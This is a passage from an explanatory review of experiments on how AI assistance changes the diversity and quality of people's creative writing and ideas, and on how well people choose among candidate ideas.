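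The same article reports that participants often typed similar prompts, so the participants themselves caused some of the convergence. Using separate conversations may add to it. Terwiesch and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for ideas for student products. The ideas' diversity was 0.679 when the model produced them in batches and 0.452 when it produced each one in a fresh session, compared with 0.773 for students' ideas. When twenty people each ask the same question in their own chat, the model can't avoid repeating ideas it gave the others.

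Some of this narrowing might come from using any aid at all. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) addressed this by comparing ChatGPT with a creativity tool that does not use AI, in a study with 36 participants. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, list that study among those in which generating ideas with AI reduced diversity. Because it had so few participants, the study is only modest evidence that ChatGPT in particular is responsible.

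### Where the similarity comes from

When a writer accepts a model's suggestions, the finished piece mixes her words with the model's, and either could make it resemble other people's work. Padmakumar and He (2023) separated the two in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* People wrote argumentative essays alone, with suggestions from GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had adjusted using human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike and less diverse in wording and content, while those written with GPT-3 showed no significant loss of diversity.

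This fits the explanation that preference training makes a model's output less varied, although the two models may also have differed in other ways. Padmakumar and He traced most of the effect to the text InstructGPT contributed. The parts people wrote themselves remained as diverse as before.

That seems to conflict with Doshi and Hauser, whose writers typed every word and still produced more similar stories. The timing of the help may explain the difference. Doshi and Hauser's writers could ask for a plot before they had one of their own. An essay writer who gets a suggestion for her next sentence may already know what she wants to argue, and can accept the sentence without changing her position. None of these experiments varied the timing alone, so this is only a plausible explanation.

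A fall in average distance also doesn't show what people's work is converging towards. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write about culturally specific subjects, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, changing both what they wrote and how they wrote it. The American participants also gained more efficiency from the suggestions than the Indian participants did.

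In such a case, one group loses more than the other. If Indian writers' essays come to resemble American ones, the difference between the two groups shrinks even if the American essays stay the same. A single diversity score would reflect that change, but the score would be the same if both groups had moved equally towards each other, which would be a very different outcome for an international publisher.

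### Fixation on an example

Researchers can test directly whether image generators affect design fixation by showing everyone the same example and counting how often its features reappear in their designs. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with 60 people on a visual design task. Those who used an AI image generator fixated more on the initial example and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people without such support.

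In this study, participants fixated on an example they had seen before using the generator. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest that results depended on how people wrote their prompts and what they did with the images. Fixation may occur when a person describes the example in her prompt and gets back polished versions of it, each of which makes the original solution look more like the natural one. An editor who asks for "more headlines like this one" would be doing much the same thing.

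That experiment measured variety within each person's set of ideas, which can change without any change in how much different people's work overlaps. Ready-made ideas may not always narrow such a set. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who saw a list of AI-generated ideas produced sets about as varied as those of people who saw no AI response. People who received a list of strategies for finding ideas produced more similar ideas, and the paper raises the concern that this similarity could persist after people stop using the model. The strategies may have narrowed people's ideas more than the examples did because people applied the same strategy each time.

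### An experiment in which AI ideas increased variety

The main contrary result comes from Ashkinaze and colleagues, who recruited 844 volunteers from 48 countries, many through Reddit and a newsletter for creative professionals. Each person thought of a creative use for each of up to five everyday objects: a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table and a bottle. Before answering, participants ranked a set of example ideas by creativity.

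In the control condition, all six examples came from people. The other four conditions varied how many of the examples ChatGPT had written (a few or more) and whether the researchers labelled those as AI. They used GPT-3.5, the free version at the time, and matched the length of its answers to human ones.

Answers also passed from one participant to the next. The first person in a control chain saw six ideas from an existing data set. The second saw five of those and the first person's answer, and so on, until each person saw the six most recent answers. After 20 people, the chain started again with new ideas. The researchers ran seven chains for each combination of object and condition, 175 in total. This design can reveal a slow drift that would not show up if each person worked separately.

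When people saw many AI examples, their ideas differed more from one another than in the control condition, whether or not the examples were labelled. For labelled examples, Cliff's delta was 0.31, meaning that a diversity value from the AI condition was higher than one from the control condition about 65% of the time. Seeing only a few AI examples raised diversity slightly when they were unlabelled, but not significantly when they were labelled.

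This is partly because answers in the control condition became more alike as people read and imitated their predecessors. The distance between ideas at the same position in different chains fell by 0.39 points per step on a 100-point scale, or about 7 points from the first person to the twentieth. With many AI examples, the estimated distance rose slightly. The control estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.73 points per step), but the difference between the two trends was statistically significant.

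Ashkinaze and colleagues found no difference in individual creativity between the conditions. They measured it by scoring the originality of each answer with a language model whose ratings correlate at about 0.9 with human ratings for these objects. Because the score covers only originality, it could miss the kind of gain in usefulness that Doshi and Hauser found.

### Why the results differ

Doshi and Hauser's control group saw no examples, while this control group saw other people's. An invented example shows how the same AI ideas could have opposite effects in the two comparisons. Suppose two people who see no examples choose the same theme 5% of the time, and half of those who see examples borrow a theme from them. If two AI ideas share a theme 30% of the time, two people who have seen AI ideas match about 11% of the time, because a quarter of pairs both borrow and match at the 30% rate,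 and the rest match at 5%. If the examples instead come from a chain of people who have already converged, so that two examples share a theme half the time, the match rate is about 16%. The AI ideas therefore reduce variety compared with seeing no examples, but increase it compared with seeing examples from people who have been copying one another.

Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly think that AI ideas partly reset the group's convergence, because the model produced them without access to the earlier answers. If so, the ideas may have helped because they came from outside the chain, and fresh ideas from human strangers might have worked just as well. The experiment had no condition with fresh human ideas, so it cannot test this possibility.

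The participants' role also differed. They saw AI ideas they hadn't asked for, mixed in with human ones, and were instructed to produce something people would find unusual or different. This is closer to browsing a shared board of suggestions than to asking a chatbot for a plot. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that working with a model may reduce variety while merely seeing its ideas increases it.

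In the same study, among people who rated their own creativity low, the number of AI ideas they saw had less effect on how closely their answers followed those ideas when the ideas were labelled as AI. The label made no such difference among people who rated themselves highly creative. When ideas were labelled, people seemed to follow them more closely for the harder objects, but the researchers call this speculative because they tested only five objects.

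### Other measures and other tasks

The evidence so far comes from many different tasks and several measures of similarity. To check whether the choice of measure matters, Terwiesch and colleagues applied three measures to their own study and three earlier ones, by Boussioux, Hubert, Stevenson and their respective colleagues. They compared ideas from models with ideas from people. Nobody in this analysis saw AI ideas before writing their own, so it tests the ideas that people might be shown, and only indirectly how seeing them affects people's work.

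The first measure is mean pairwise similarity, and the second is similarity to the group's average, as in Doshi and Hauser. The third uses a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the ideas with the shortest possible total length of links, and takes the average link length. The measures can give different results. For example, ten ideas might form two tight clusters of five, with a distance of 0.1 between ideas in the same cluster and 0.8 between ideas in different ones. The mean pairwise distance is 0.49, which suggests decent variety. The spanning tree has eight short links and one long one, so its average is only 0.18, which reflects that the ten ideas are essentially variations on two.

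All three measures pointed the same way in every comparison. The table shows diversity on the pairwise measure.

| Task | Model | Human diversity | AI diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for students | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Unmet needs in a circular economy | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.36–0.55 |
| Solutions to those needs | GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.32–0.44 |
| Consequences task (a test of creative thinking) | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
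| Unusual uses for objects | GPT-3 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The direction of the difference is therefore the same across measures, but its size depends heavily on the task, the model or both. Pooled across the five data sets, AI ideas were 0.09 more similar than human ones (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). The consistency is somewhat less impressive than the number of comparisons suggests, because 12 of the 16 comparisons between a human and an AI pool come from the circular-economy study, which used 54 human ideas.

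Terwiesch and colleagues also report standardised effects as large as 5.5, which is extremely rare in psychology. They average each idea's similarity to all the others before comparing groups. If they calculated the standardised effects from those averages, the effects will look larger than they would in a comparison of single pairs, because averaging removes most of the variation between pairs. The raw gaps in the table are easier to interpret.

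The gap in variety between AI and human ideas is smallest for unusual uses of objects, the task Ashkinaze and colleagues used, with a prompt adapted from the same study by Stevenson and colleagues. This offers another reason for their contrary result. If ChatGPT's ideas for a tyre were nearly as varied as fresh human ones, they could add variety to a group whose ideas were converging, without pulling everyone towards one answer. Their experiment used a different model, so the gap may not have been the same. But an experiment with the same design on product ideas, where AI output is much less varied, might give the opposite result.

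Measured diversity also depends on the reference point. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) had people propose an idea and then refine it with a model, and measured how far each version was from the average of the initial ideas. When the model led or offered suggestions, the refined ideas were closer to that average. This measure can detect convergence on the initial average, but if everyone had moved to the same new idea far from it, the measure would have shown a rise in diversity.

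Less variety also isn't always a loss. In the student-product data, the less a human idea resembled the nearest AI idea, the less consumers wanted to buy the product. When Terwiesch and colleagues split the ideas at the median for both novelty and purchase intent, people and GPT-4 had the same number of ideas in the group that scored high on both. Much of the extra human variety came from novel but unpopular ideas. A company that needs one exceptional product may still want to search through those ideas, but a newsroom that needs forty usable headlines may not.

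### Newer models and unchanged candidates

All the models in these experiments are now old. Doshi and Hauser used the first version of GPT-4, Ashkinaze and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and the essay study used models older than either. The ideas that Meincke and colleagues reanalysed also came from people using GPT-3.5, as Prochazka and colleagues note.

Newer models do not always produce more varied ideas. In tests by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 scored about 0.75 for the diversity of their ideas for student products, close to the students' 0.77. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored only 0.50, lower than the 2023 version of GPT-4, because a disproportionate number of its ideas were desk organisers.

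These scores also come from ideas generated in batches of 100. They may overstate the diversity that separate users would see, since GPT-4o's score fell so far when each idea came from its own session. Even if a 2026 model proposed more varied stories than GPT-4 did, its diversity score wouldn't show how much writers would borrow from it, and they might borrow more if its ideas were better.

The experiments apply only partly to an editor who just picks among candidates, because they test exposure to ideas and not selection alone. Participants in the chain experiment ranked their examples, which is close to choosing, but then had to submit a new idea. People who used ChatGPT to design toys could presumably submit its answer almost unchanged, but they could also rewrite it or ask again.

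Pure selection could well narrow work more than exposure does, because the person choosing adds no words or plot. If everyone asked GPT-4o for a student product in a separate session and submitted the first answer, the pool's diversity would be about 0.45. Doshi and Hauser's writers supplied their own words and most of the story, and the diversity of their stories fell by less than 0.02 on the pairwise scale. The embedding models and tasks differ, so the ratio between these numbers means little. But they suggest that much of the variety in the stories came from what the writers contributed themselves.

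## Does it matter which part of the work the human does?

If much of the variety in AI-assisted stories comes from what the writers add, it matters which of their additions produce it. An editor working with a model can decide what a headline is about, write it, comment on it, rework the last version or just approve it. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a narrative review of research on creative thinking, notes that none of the collaboration studies it covers directly compared having AI generate and a human evaluate with other ways of dividing the work. Three experiments have made this kind of comparison. In all three, people who only evaluated added little variety, but the effects on quality differed.

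### One human role in an AI chain

Li and colleagues split the writing of a short story into six stages: a plan, a draft, a review, a revision, a second review and a second revision. A different contributor took each stage and passed the result on. In one condition all six contributors were people, and in another all six were separate sessions of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In the other four, people took a single role (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) and the AI did the rest. Everyone aimed to make the story as creative as possible.

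The 333 participants were American adults recruited through Prolific. Planners had to write at least 60 words and everyone else at least 100. Li and colleagues used four story prompts and aimed for six chains per prompt, or 24 per condition. Each chain produced a draft and two revisions. They discarded 40 of the 467 stories for containing or building on a contribution that looked AI-written or copied. One sign was a story about a dragon and a world without pain that appeared in several unrelated chains and had nothing to do with the prompt. Another 227 people rated the remaining 427 stories.

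The all-AI stories scored higher for creativity than the all-human ones (5.10 compared with 4.35 out of 7) but were much less varied. For one prompt, two separate AI chains produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the daughter he has lost. The four mixed conditions fell between the all-AI and all-human conditions in diversity.

| Human role | People per chain | AI stages after the last human one | Diversity of the final stories |
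|---|---|---|---|
| None (all AI) | 0 | – | 0.19 |
| Reviewing | 2 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Writing | 1 | 4 | 0.28 |
| Planning | 1 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Revising | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Every role (all human) | 6 | 0 | 0.53 |

The paper's results text once labels the 0.40 "Human Review", but that value is for revising. Li and colleagues do not say which version of the stories the two baselines describe. Diversity in all-human chains fell by 0.11 between the draft and the second revision, so the all-human figure for final stories alone may be somewhat below 0.53.

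Chains in which humans did only the planning, only the writing or only the revising all produced significantly more variety than all-AI chains and significantly less than all-human ones. Human revising produced more variety than human planning, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Revising also had the advantage of involving more people. Each chain has two revisions, so two people worked on each story when humans revised, compared with one when humans planned or wrote.

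Human planning preserved more variety than human writing, even though more AI stages followed it. A human contribution therefore doesn't simply fade with each later AI stage, although such fading would explain why human revising did well. At the draft stage, variety was about equal for human planning and human writing, roughly 0.2 above the all-AI level. AI review and revision then removed 0.04 from the stories with human plans and 0.076 from those with human drafts. Li and colleagues suggest that the AI kept most of the elements in a human plan, whereas people who wrote from an AI plan were anchored by it from the start. The way variety was measured may also contribute, because part of what makes a human draft distinctive is its wording, which an AI reviser smooths away. A human plan has already lost its original wording by the time the AI has written the draft, so later revisions have less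 to remove.

How well planning works also depends on how much the plan contains. The target length for the AI's drafts was 100 to 200 words, so a plan of 60 words or more could determine most of the story. An editor who types "delay" into a prompt box also guides the model but decides far less.

### Why comments changed so little

Reviewers read the story and wrote about its strengths, its weaknesses and how to make it more creative. The diversity of their chains was indistinguishable from that of all-AI chains at every stage, even though two people had worked on each story.

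Li and colleagues' explanation is that the AI reviser was free to ignore the comments and usually did little with them. The AI's general revising habits fit this explanation. Li and colleagues had another model classify the changes made in the all-human and all-AI chains, and 44% of the AI's changes were rewording, while another 10% added detail. In one revision, the AI changed "rendering her unseen" to "shielding her from the eyes", which still meant that the time traveller was invisible. People more often removed parts of a story or gave them a new function. One human reviser received a draft about a young man asleep on a bench, which had little to do with the prompt, and turned the scene into an AI's first moments of consciousness. The story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

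A reviewer who wanted a change on that scale could not insist on it. The second reviewer saw only the latest version of the story, so nobody could point out that the reviser had ignored the first set of comments. Reviewers may also have asked for similar things because they were reading similar stories. Li and colleagues report their classification only for the all-human and all-AI chains, so their account of how AI revisers treated human comments is plausible but not backed by a measured rate.

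The reviewers may not have noticed, since they rated their own creative contribution about as highly as people in the other roles rated theirs. They enjoyed the work less than the writers did, by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points on a seven-point scale.

### What the roles cost in creativity

Among the mixed conditions, the final stories scored highest for creativity when people reviewed (5.33) and lowest when people revised (4.54). Li and colleagues conclude that human revision increases variety but reduces creativity, while human planning preserves the creativity of the all-AI chains. The evidence for both claims is thin. After correction for multiple comparisons, the mixed conditions did not differ significantly from one another in creativity, and only reviewing differed significantly from either baseline. With 22 to 24 complete chains per condition, a real loss from planning could easily have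 gone undetected, and the apparent loss from revising may be partly due to chance.

To advise on which role to choose, the researchers put creativity and diversity on a common scale and calculated a weighted sum for each role. Reviewing scored best when diversity had less than about 20% of the weight, planning between 20% and 50%, and revising above that. These boundaries are less precise than they look because they depend on the same uncertain creativity scores. The finding that reviewing adds less variety than the other roles is much more secure, because nearly every story in the other three conditions had a higher diversity score than a typical all-AI story.

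The model's settings may have exaggerated the gap between it and people. Li and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo at a temperature of 0.5, which makes its output less random than the default of 1, and used the same random seed throughout. When they repeated the all-AI chains at a temperature of 1 with fresh seeds, or gave each AI contributor a different persona, the stories became more varied, but still less so than the human ones. They did not repeat the mixed conditions with these changes. Neither the writers nor the raters were professionals, and the fixed sequence of stages doesn't reflect how people work when they discover their plot while writing.

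### Copying, finishing, drafting and supplying ideas

Nguyen and colleagues divided up a much shorter task. Participants either proposed a one-sentence scientific hypothesis for an odd situation, such as stars vanishing from the sky one by one, or wrote a story of three to five sentences around three given words. There were four tasks of each type, and the researchers collected about 50 answers for each task under each arrangement. They measured effort by the time people took. The arrangements divided the work as follows:

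- *Copying:* the AI does everything. The researchers took these answers straight from the model, without participants.
- *Finishing:* the AI supplies ideas and a draft, and the person edits it into a final answer.
- *Drafting:* the person supplies ideas and a draft, and the AI edits it.
- *Supplying ideas:* the person gives ideas and the AI writes the answer. The person can change the ideas and ask for another version.
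- *Writing from AI ideas:* the AI gives ideas and the person writes the answer, with new ideas available on request.

With a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, copying the AI's answer raised quality the most, took the least time and reduced diversity the most. People saved time when they finished an AI draft but hardly any when the AI finished theirs, although that produced better-rated answers. Both approaches preserved more variety than copying but less than unaided work.

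People who wrote from AI ideas produced more varied hypotheses than unaided people did, and only slightly less varied stories. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the answer, variety was lower on both types of task. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that a human plan preserved more variety than human writing, but in their experiment the AI revised each draft twice. Before those revisions, human plans and human drafts had produced about the same variety. Both experiments therefore suggest that a person's wording protects variety only if no model rewrites it afterwards.

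Because a comparison of embeddings can count new wording as a new idea, Nguyen and colleagues also had three people sort hypotheses by hand. The sorters saw 20 answers at a time, without knowing their source, and grouped those that expressed the same or a very similar idea. Twenty answers from unaided people formed 7.5 groups on average, while twenty from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in March 2026, formed 1.8. When people wrote their own hypotheses after seeing GPT-5.4's ideas, their answers formed 7.7 groups. The check covered only two tasks, but the difference is far too large to be explained by phrasing.

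### When people can decline the help

Most experiments assign people to use AI, but in ordinary work people can refuse it. In a further study with GPT-5.4 and the hypothesis tasks, Nguyen and colleagues offered each of three groups of 50 people one kind of help, which they could accept or decline. The results below cover everyone in each group, including those who declined, and are scaled so that the value for people working without AI is 1.

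| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to finish | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas to write from | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

When people did more of the work themselves, the results were more varied but lower in quality, and the work took longer. Only half the people accepted an answer they could have copied, so much of the work was still unaided, which is one reason diversity fell by only 16%.

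The researchers also collected answers from people who were required to use the drafts or ideas, and took the copied answers directly from the model. Because average quality changes linearly with adoption, those results can be scaled up to a group in which everyone uses the AI. By that calculation, copied answers scored about 62% higher than unaided ones, but answers that people finished from an AI draft scored only about 21% higher. Human editing apparently removed most of the model's advantage with the raters. Li and colleagues found the same tendency when people revised AI stories, but their result was not statistically significant.

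Raters in the main experiment usually scored each answer only once, on whether it was usable and how creative it was. Such a score may fall when a person replaces a striking but absurd hypothesis with a duller one that could be true.

### A new source can add variety while few people use it

The adoption formula of Nguyen and colleagues averages the differences between pairs of works when a fraction *x* of people use the same AI. Collecting the powers of *x* shows when AI adds variety:

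$$D(x)=D_{\text{unaided}}+2x\,(D_{\text{mixed}}-D_{\text{unaided}})-x^2\,(2D_{\text{mixed}}-D_{\text{unaided}}-D_{\text{assisted}})$$

When *x* is small, the *x*² term has little effect. Diversity then rises if an assisted work differs more from a typical unaided work than two unaided works differ from each other, even if the assisted works are very similar to one another. When asked why the stars are disappearing, people suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy and an artist erasing an illusion, while the model's answers repeatedly involved sheets and waves of dark matter. The first dark-matter hypothesis someone submits adds something new to the pool, but the thirtieth does not.

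For example, let the difference be 0.50 between two unaided works, 0.30 between two assisted works and 0.55 between one of each. At 20% adoption,

$$D=0.64\times0.50+0.04\times0.30+0.32\times0.55=0.508$$

Diversity starts at 0.50 and rises slightly, peaking when a sixth of people use the system. It returns to 0.50 at a third, then drops to 0.475 at half and 0.30 at full adoption. A publisher that tries a tool with a few of its writers could therefore measure a small gain in variety, yet lose a great deal of variety by giving the tool to everyone.

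The AI's effect depends on how many people use it and on how much of its answer they keep, which varies from person to person. Nguyen and colleagues describe assisted work as a blend, in which a share *λ* of the answers resemble the AI's own and the rest resemble unaided ones. If that description were exact, only the product of *λ* and *x* would matter. In the example, a fifth of people copying the AI would then have the same effect as everyone using it with *λ* at 0.2. The AI's estimated influence was higher in the arrangements where it produced the final answer.

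They tested this by predicting one arrangement's diversity curve from data on the others. A formula that used the AI's own variety, its distance from human work and its influence had an average error of 0.016, compared with 0.031 for one that used only the adoption rate. All the predictions were for the same tasks, so they do not show that anyone could forecast a tool's effect on a newsroom. There was better support for the assumption that mixing aided and unaided answers can simulate adoption. When people chose for themselves whether to use the AI, diversity was within 0.03 of the simulated value in all three groups. Quality was lower than simulated in every group, possibly because the people who accepted help differed from those who declined it.

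### Several models instead of one

Nguyen and colleagues repeated all five arrangements with more varied AI answers. The answers came from five models by different developers instead of one, and each model was prompted to respond as a particular persona, such as a crime-novel enthusiast from Washington. The table shows the change in diversity when everyone uses the AI, as a share of the diversity of unaided work.

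| Arrangement | Hypotheses | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the AI's answer | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| AI finishes a human draft | +0.14 | +0.18 |
| AI writes from human ideas | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Person finishes an AI draft | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Person writes from AI ideas | −0.02 | +0.08 |

The less people contributed, the more the variety of their work depended on the variety of the AI's ideas. People who write their own answers supply most of the variety themselves, so a wider range of AI ideas changes little. An organisation whose staff mostly approve AI output would have much more to gain from varying the source of that output.

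In the copying arrangement, personas accounted for more than half of the gain in diversity. Adding them to the original Qwen model raised diversity by 0.24 for hypotheses and 0.31 for stories, and adding the other four models raised it by a further 0.20 and 0.15. The gain was only in diversity across people. Each person still received an answer from one model and one persona at a time, so they would not necessarily have seen a wider range of options. Personas also made the AI's work more varied in the story chains of Li and colleagues, though still less varied than people's.

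### Approving a story from the first idea to the last edit

Neither copying an answer nor commenting on one gives a person much say. An approver who can reject the AI's work at each step should have more influence. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested this with 285 students who wrote a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. They randomly assigned the students to one of three ways of using it:

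- *Human Confirmation:* the student asked ChatGPT for a list of story ideas and picked one or asked for more. ChatGPT then produced the outline, the text and the edits, and the student approved each or told it to try again. The instructions forbade students from offering ideas of their own.
- *Human Creativity:* the student came up with the idea and the outline without AI. ChatGPT wrote and edited the story, and the student again approved or rejected the result.
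- *Copilot:* the student and ChatGPT worked together at every stage.

Students reported spending 36% less time on the second story than on the first, and the saving did not differ significantly between the approving group and the others. Some of it may have come from practice, because everyone wrote the first story without AI.

Four raters, two of them fellow students, scored each story from 1 to 7. The change in overall quality from students' first stories was 0.43 points worse in the Human Confirmation group than in the Copilot group (p = 0.007). It was also 0.27 points worse than in the Human Creativity group, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079). The Human Confirmation group's average rating for how interesting their stories were fell from 4.96 when they wrote alone to 4.72. Students who had written well without AI did worse under Human Confirmation than under the other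 two designs.

To measure variety, Hosanagar and Ahn calculated how similar each story was to the average of its group. Similarity averaged 0.779 for Human Confirmation, 0.743 for Copilot, 0.710 for Human Creativity and 0.647 for stories written without AI. Squaring these scores converts them to the pairwise scale, where they correspond to diversities of about 0.39, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.58. Students who supplied the idea and outline therefore kept more than half of the variety lost by students who only gave approval, even though ChatGPT wrote the text in both groups.

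The results for genre were similar but weaker. Human Confirmation stories were more alike in genre than unaided ones (0.592 compared with 0.532), and the other two groups showed no significant increase. However, the model that labelled the stories using nine genres assigned an average of 4.1 to each Human Confirmation story, compared with 3.5 to each unaided one. Stories with more genres are more likely to share one, so the method may account for some of the increase.

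Students in the Human Confirmation group were also less satisfied with the process and found it less flexible, though these results are somewhat unclear. Their flexibility ratings fell from 5.10 to 4.31, but Hosanagar and Ahn found no statistically significant difference between groups in the size of the change. In essays about the experience, these students expressed less pride in their stories than students in the other groups, and one described feeling "super removed from the content of the story".

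### Where the three experiments agree and disagree

In all three experiments, a group's work varied least when its members contributed neither ideas nor words. This held whether people commented on an AI story, took answers straight from a model or approved text step by step, and it held across different models, measures and lengths of text. Approval itself does not seem to be the cause. Students in the Human Creativity group also only approved text once ChatGPT began to write, but they had already decided what the story was about, and their stories were the most varied of the three AI groups. In the library example, an editor who tells the model that the news is the delay and then approves one of its headlines is in a much better position than one who approves a headline about whatever the model selected as the news.

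The experiments had conflicting results on quality. Leaving the most to the AI produced the best-rated answers in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment and the highest creativity scores in Li and colleagues', but the worst stories in Hosanagar and Ahn's. The most likely reason is that Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment used the weakest of the three models, ChatGPT 3.5, and gave students 105 minutes to plan and write a story. The paid participants in the other two experiments had at most 20 minutes and worked with better models. As models improve, editors may therefore lose less quality when they only approve the AI's work. The loss of variety has a different cause and won't necessarily shrink in the same way, since GPT-5.4 still produced fewer than two distinct ideas in 20 answers.

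None of this measures the effect of choosing from a fixed set of options. The reviewers in the story chains could not choose anything, and the copied answers involved no people. Hosanagar and Ahn's students picked an idea from a list, but they also approved an outline, a text and a round of edits, so the results don't isolate the effect of picking the idea. Nobody varied how many ideas were on the list or how different they were. Nobody asked participants, before showing them the AI's version, what they would have written themselves, so it is unclear whether the approvers settled for stories they did not much like or came to think the model's ideas were good.

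## How well do people choose from a set of options?

The best-of-*n* calculations assumed an editor who always recognises the best headline. Real editors make mistakes, and what they gain from having a choice depends on how good their judgement is. Suppose each candidate has a true quality and an apparent quality, meaning how good it looks to the editor, and that both are normally distributed with a correlation of *r*. The editor picks the candidate that looks best. A candidate that looks one standard deviation better than average is, on average, only *r* standard deviations better, so

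$$\text{expected gain} = r \times \text{gain of a perfect judge}$$

A perfect judge gains 0.56 standard deviations from two independent candidates and 2.25 from fifty. An editor whose *r* is 0.8 therefore gains 0.45 from two candidates, while an editor whose *r* is 0.2 needs fifty to gain the same amount. Extra candidates don't help if *r* is zero, and they make the result worse if the editor tends to prefer lower-quality work.

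People who recommend generating lots of ideas usually assume that someone will choose well among them. Terwiesch and colleagues, for example, say the quality of the best idea depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how much their quality varies. Bad ideas do no harm in this account because someone can always discard them. Psychologists who have watched people choose among ideas are less confident that people discard the right ones.

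### Feasible ideas before original ones

Most of this research comes from the study of brainstorming, in which people produce as many ideas as they can and put off criticising them. The method rests on the belief that more ideas lead to a better final choice. Groups that produce more ideas do produce more good ones. But Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe point out in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* that earlier research found no relation between the number of ideas and the quality of the ones people selected. We would expect this result if *r* were close to zero.

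In his doctoral dissertation, *From Quantity to Quality*, Rietzschel (2005) tried to find out why. He gave 55 psychology students 15 minutes to think of improvements to the teaching in their department, then asked them to choose their best idea. Some students first crossed out their weak ideas, which left ten on average. Others first marked their promising ones, which left about six, and a third group chose straight away. He also told half the students that a good idea is both original and feasible. Neither the screening nor the definition made a significant difference. In every group, the chosen ideas were about as original and as feasible as the students' ideas in general, although the students were fairly certain they had picked the best one (3.75 on a five-point scale).

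The experiment had about nine students in each of its six groups, however, so it could have missed a useful improvement. In one group, the chosen ideas averaged 2.80 out of 5 for originality, compared with 2.19 for all of the group's ideas, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

A second, larger experiment was more like a generate-and-select workflow, because the 85 students chose among ideas they had not produced. Each student picked four ideas from the same list of 50, which came from earlier brainstorming sessions. Rietzschel asked half the students for the "best" ideas and the other half for the "most creative" ones. Trained raters had scored every idea from 1 to 5.

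| Ideas | Originality | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 on the list | 2.18 | 2.94 |
| Chosen as "best" | 1.96 | 3.00 |
| Chosen as "most creative" | 2.78 | 2.79 |

Students who wanted the best ideas picked ones that were less original than a random draw from the list would have been. They could recognise originality, since their average ratings agreed closely with those of the trained raters, and they found original ideas when asked for creative ones. They hadn't overlooked ideas either, because half the students rated all 50 for originality, feasibility and desirability before choosing, and their choices were no better. Their choices depended on what they were looking for. The harder students said they had tried to find the "best" ideas, the more they said they had looked for feasible and desirable ones, and the less they said they had looked for original ones.

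In a 2010 article, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe also concluded that people select poorly mainly because they prefer feasible and desirable ideas. Requiring people to choose creative or original ideas corrected this, but those people were less satisfied, and the ideas they chose were rated less effective.

Whether this is "poor selection" is debatable. The students would have had to live with any changes to their own courses, so it was reasonable for them to prefer changes that might happen. Their choices were poor only if the department needed originality. Similarly, an editor with a library story usually needs a clear and accurate headline more than a surprising one. The preference for the usual options is more of a concern for collective diversity, which falls when many people share it.

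The preference may be stronger when people expect to carry out the idea they choose. *Instructing children to construct ideas into products alters children’s creative idea selection* reports a randomised field experiment in which primary school pupils chose less original ideas when they expected to build them. An editor choosing a headline is in much the same position, because she is about to publish it.

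### Creators, managers and circus acts

Choosing a feasible idea is sensible if it also turns out to be the more successful one. Berg (2016) could check this in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* because he compared people's predictions with an audience's opinions. He collected more than 150 videos of circus acts and asked 339 circus professionals to watch ten each. According to Lee's (2016) account for Stanford's business school, they predicted how much the audience would like each act, share it and support it with money. Berg then showed the acts to 13,248 people.

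Some of the circus professionals created acts, some were managers who chose acts for shows, and some did both. The creators overestimated their own acts but predicted the success of other people's novel acts better than the managers did. Managers tended to undervalue novelty, even though most of them had once been creators. According to Quartz's *The best judge of your ideas isn’t your boss—it’s your co-workers*, the managers did no better than a panel of people with no circus background. Professionals who both created and managed were more accurate than those who only managed.

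People choose their careers, so the difference might have come from the sort of person who becomes a manager. Berg therefore ran a laboratory experiment with randomly assigned roles. "Creators" invented new products, while "managers" wrote criteria for judging new products. Both groups then ranked four product ideas whose popularity with consumers Berg already knew. The creators were significantly more likely to put the most popular idea first.

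That idea was also highly novel, so the laboratory result doesn't show whether a few minutes of inventing made people better judges or just made them like novelty more. Either change would have improved their rankings. If the novel product had failed, a greater liking for novelty would have made their rankings worse. The circus study is more informative on this point because some of its novel acts failed, but it lacks random assignment.

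The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* connects Berg's findings to a study by Jennifer Mueller and colleagues. People in that study overwhelmingly said they valued creativity, but when they were uncertain, a hidden bias against it made them worse at recognising a creative idea. The library editor is in a similar situation near a deadline, when she has little time to find out whether an unusual headline will work.

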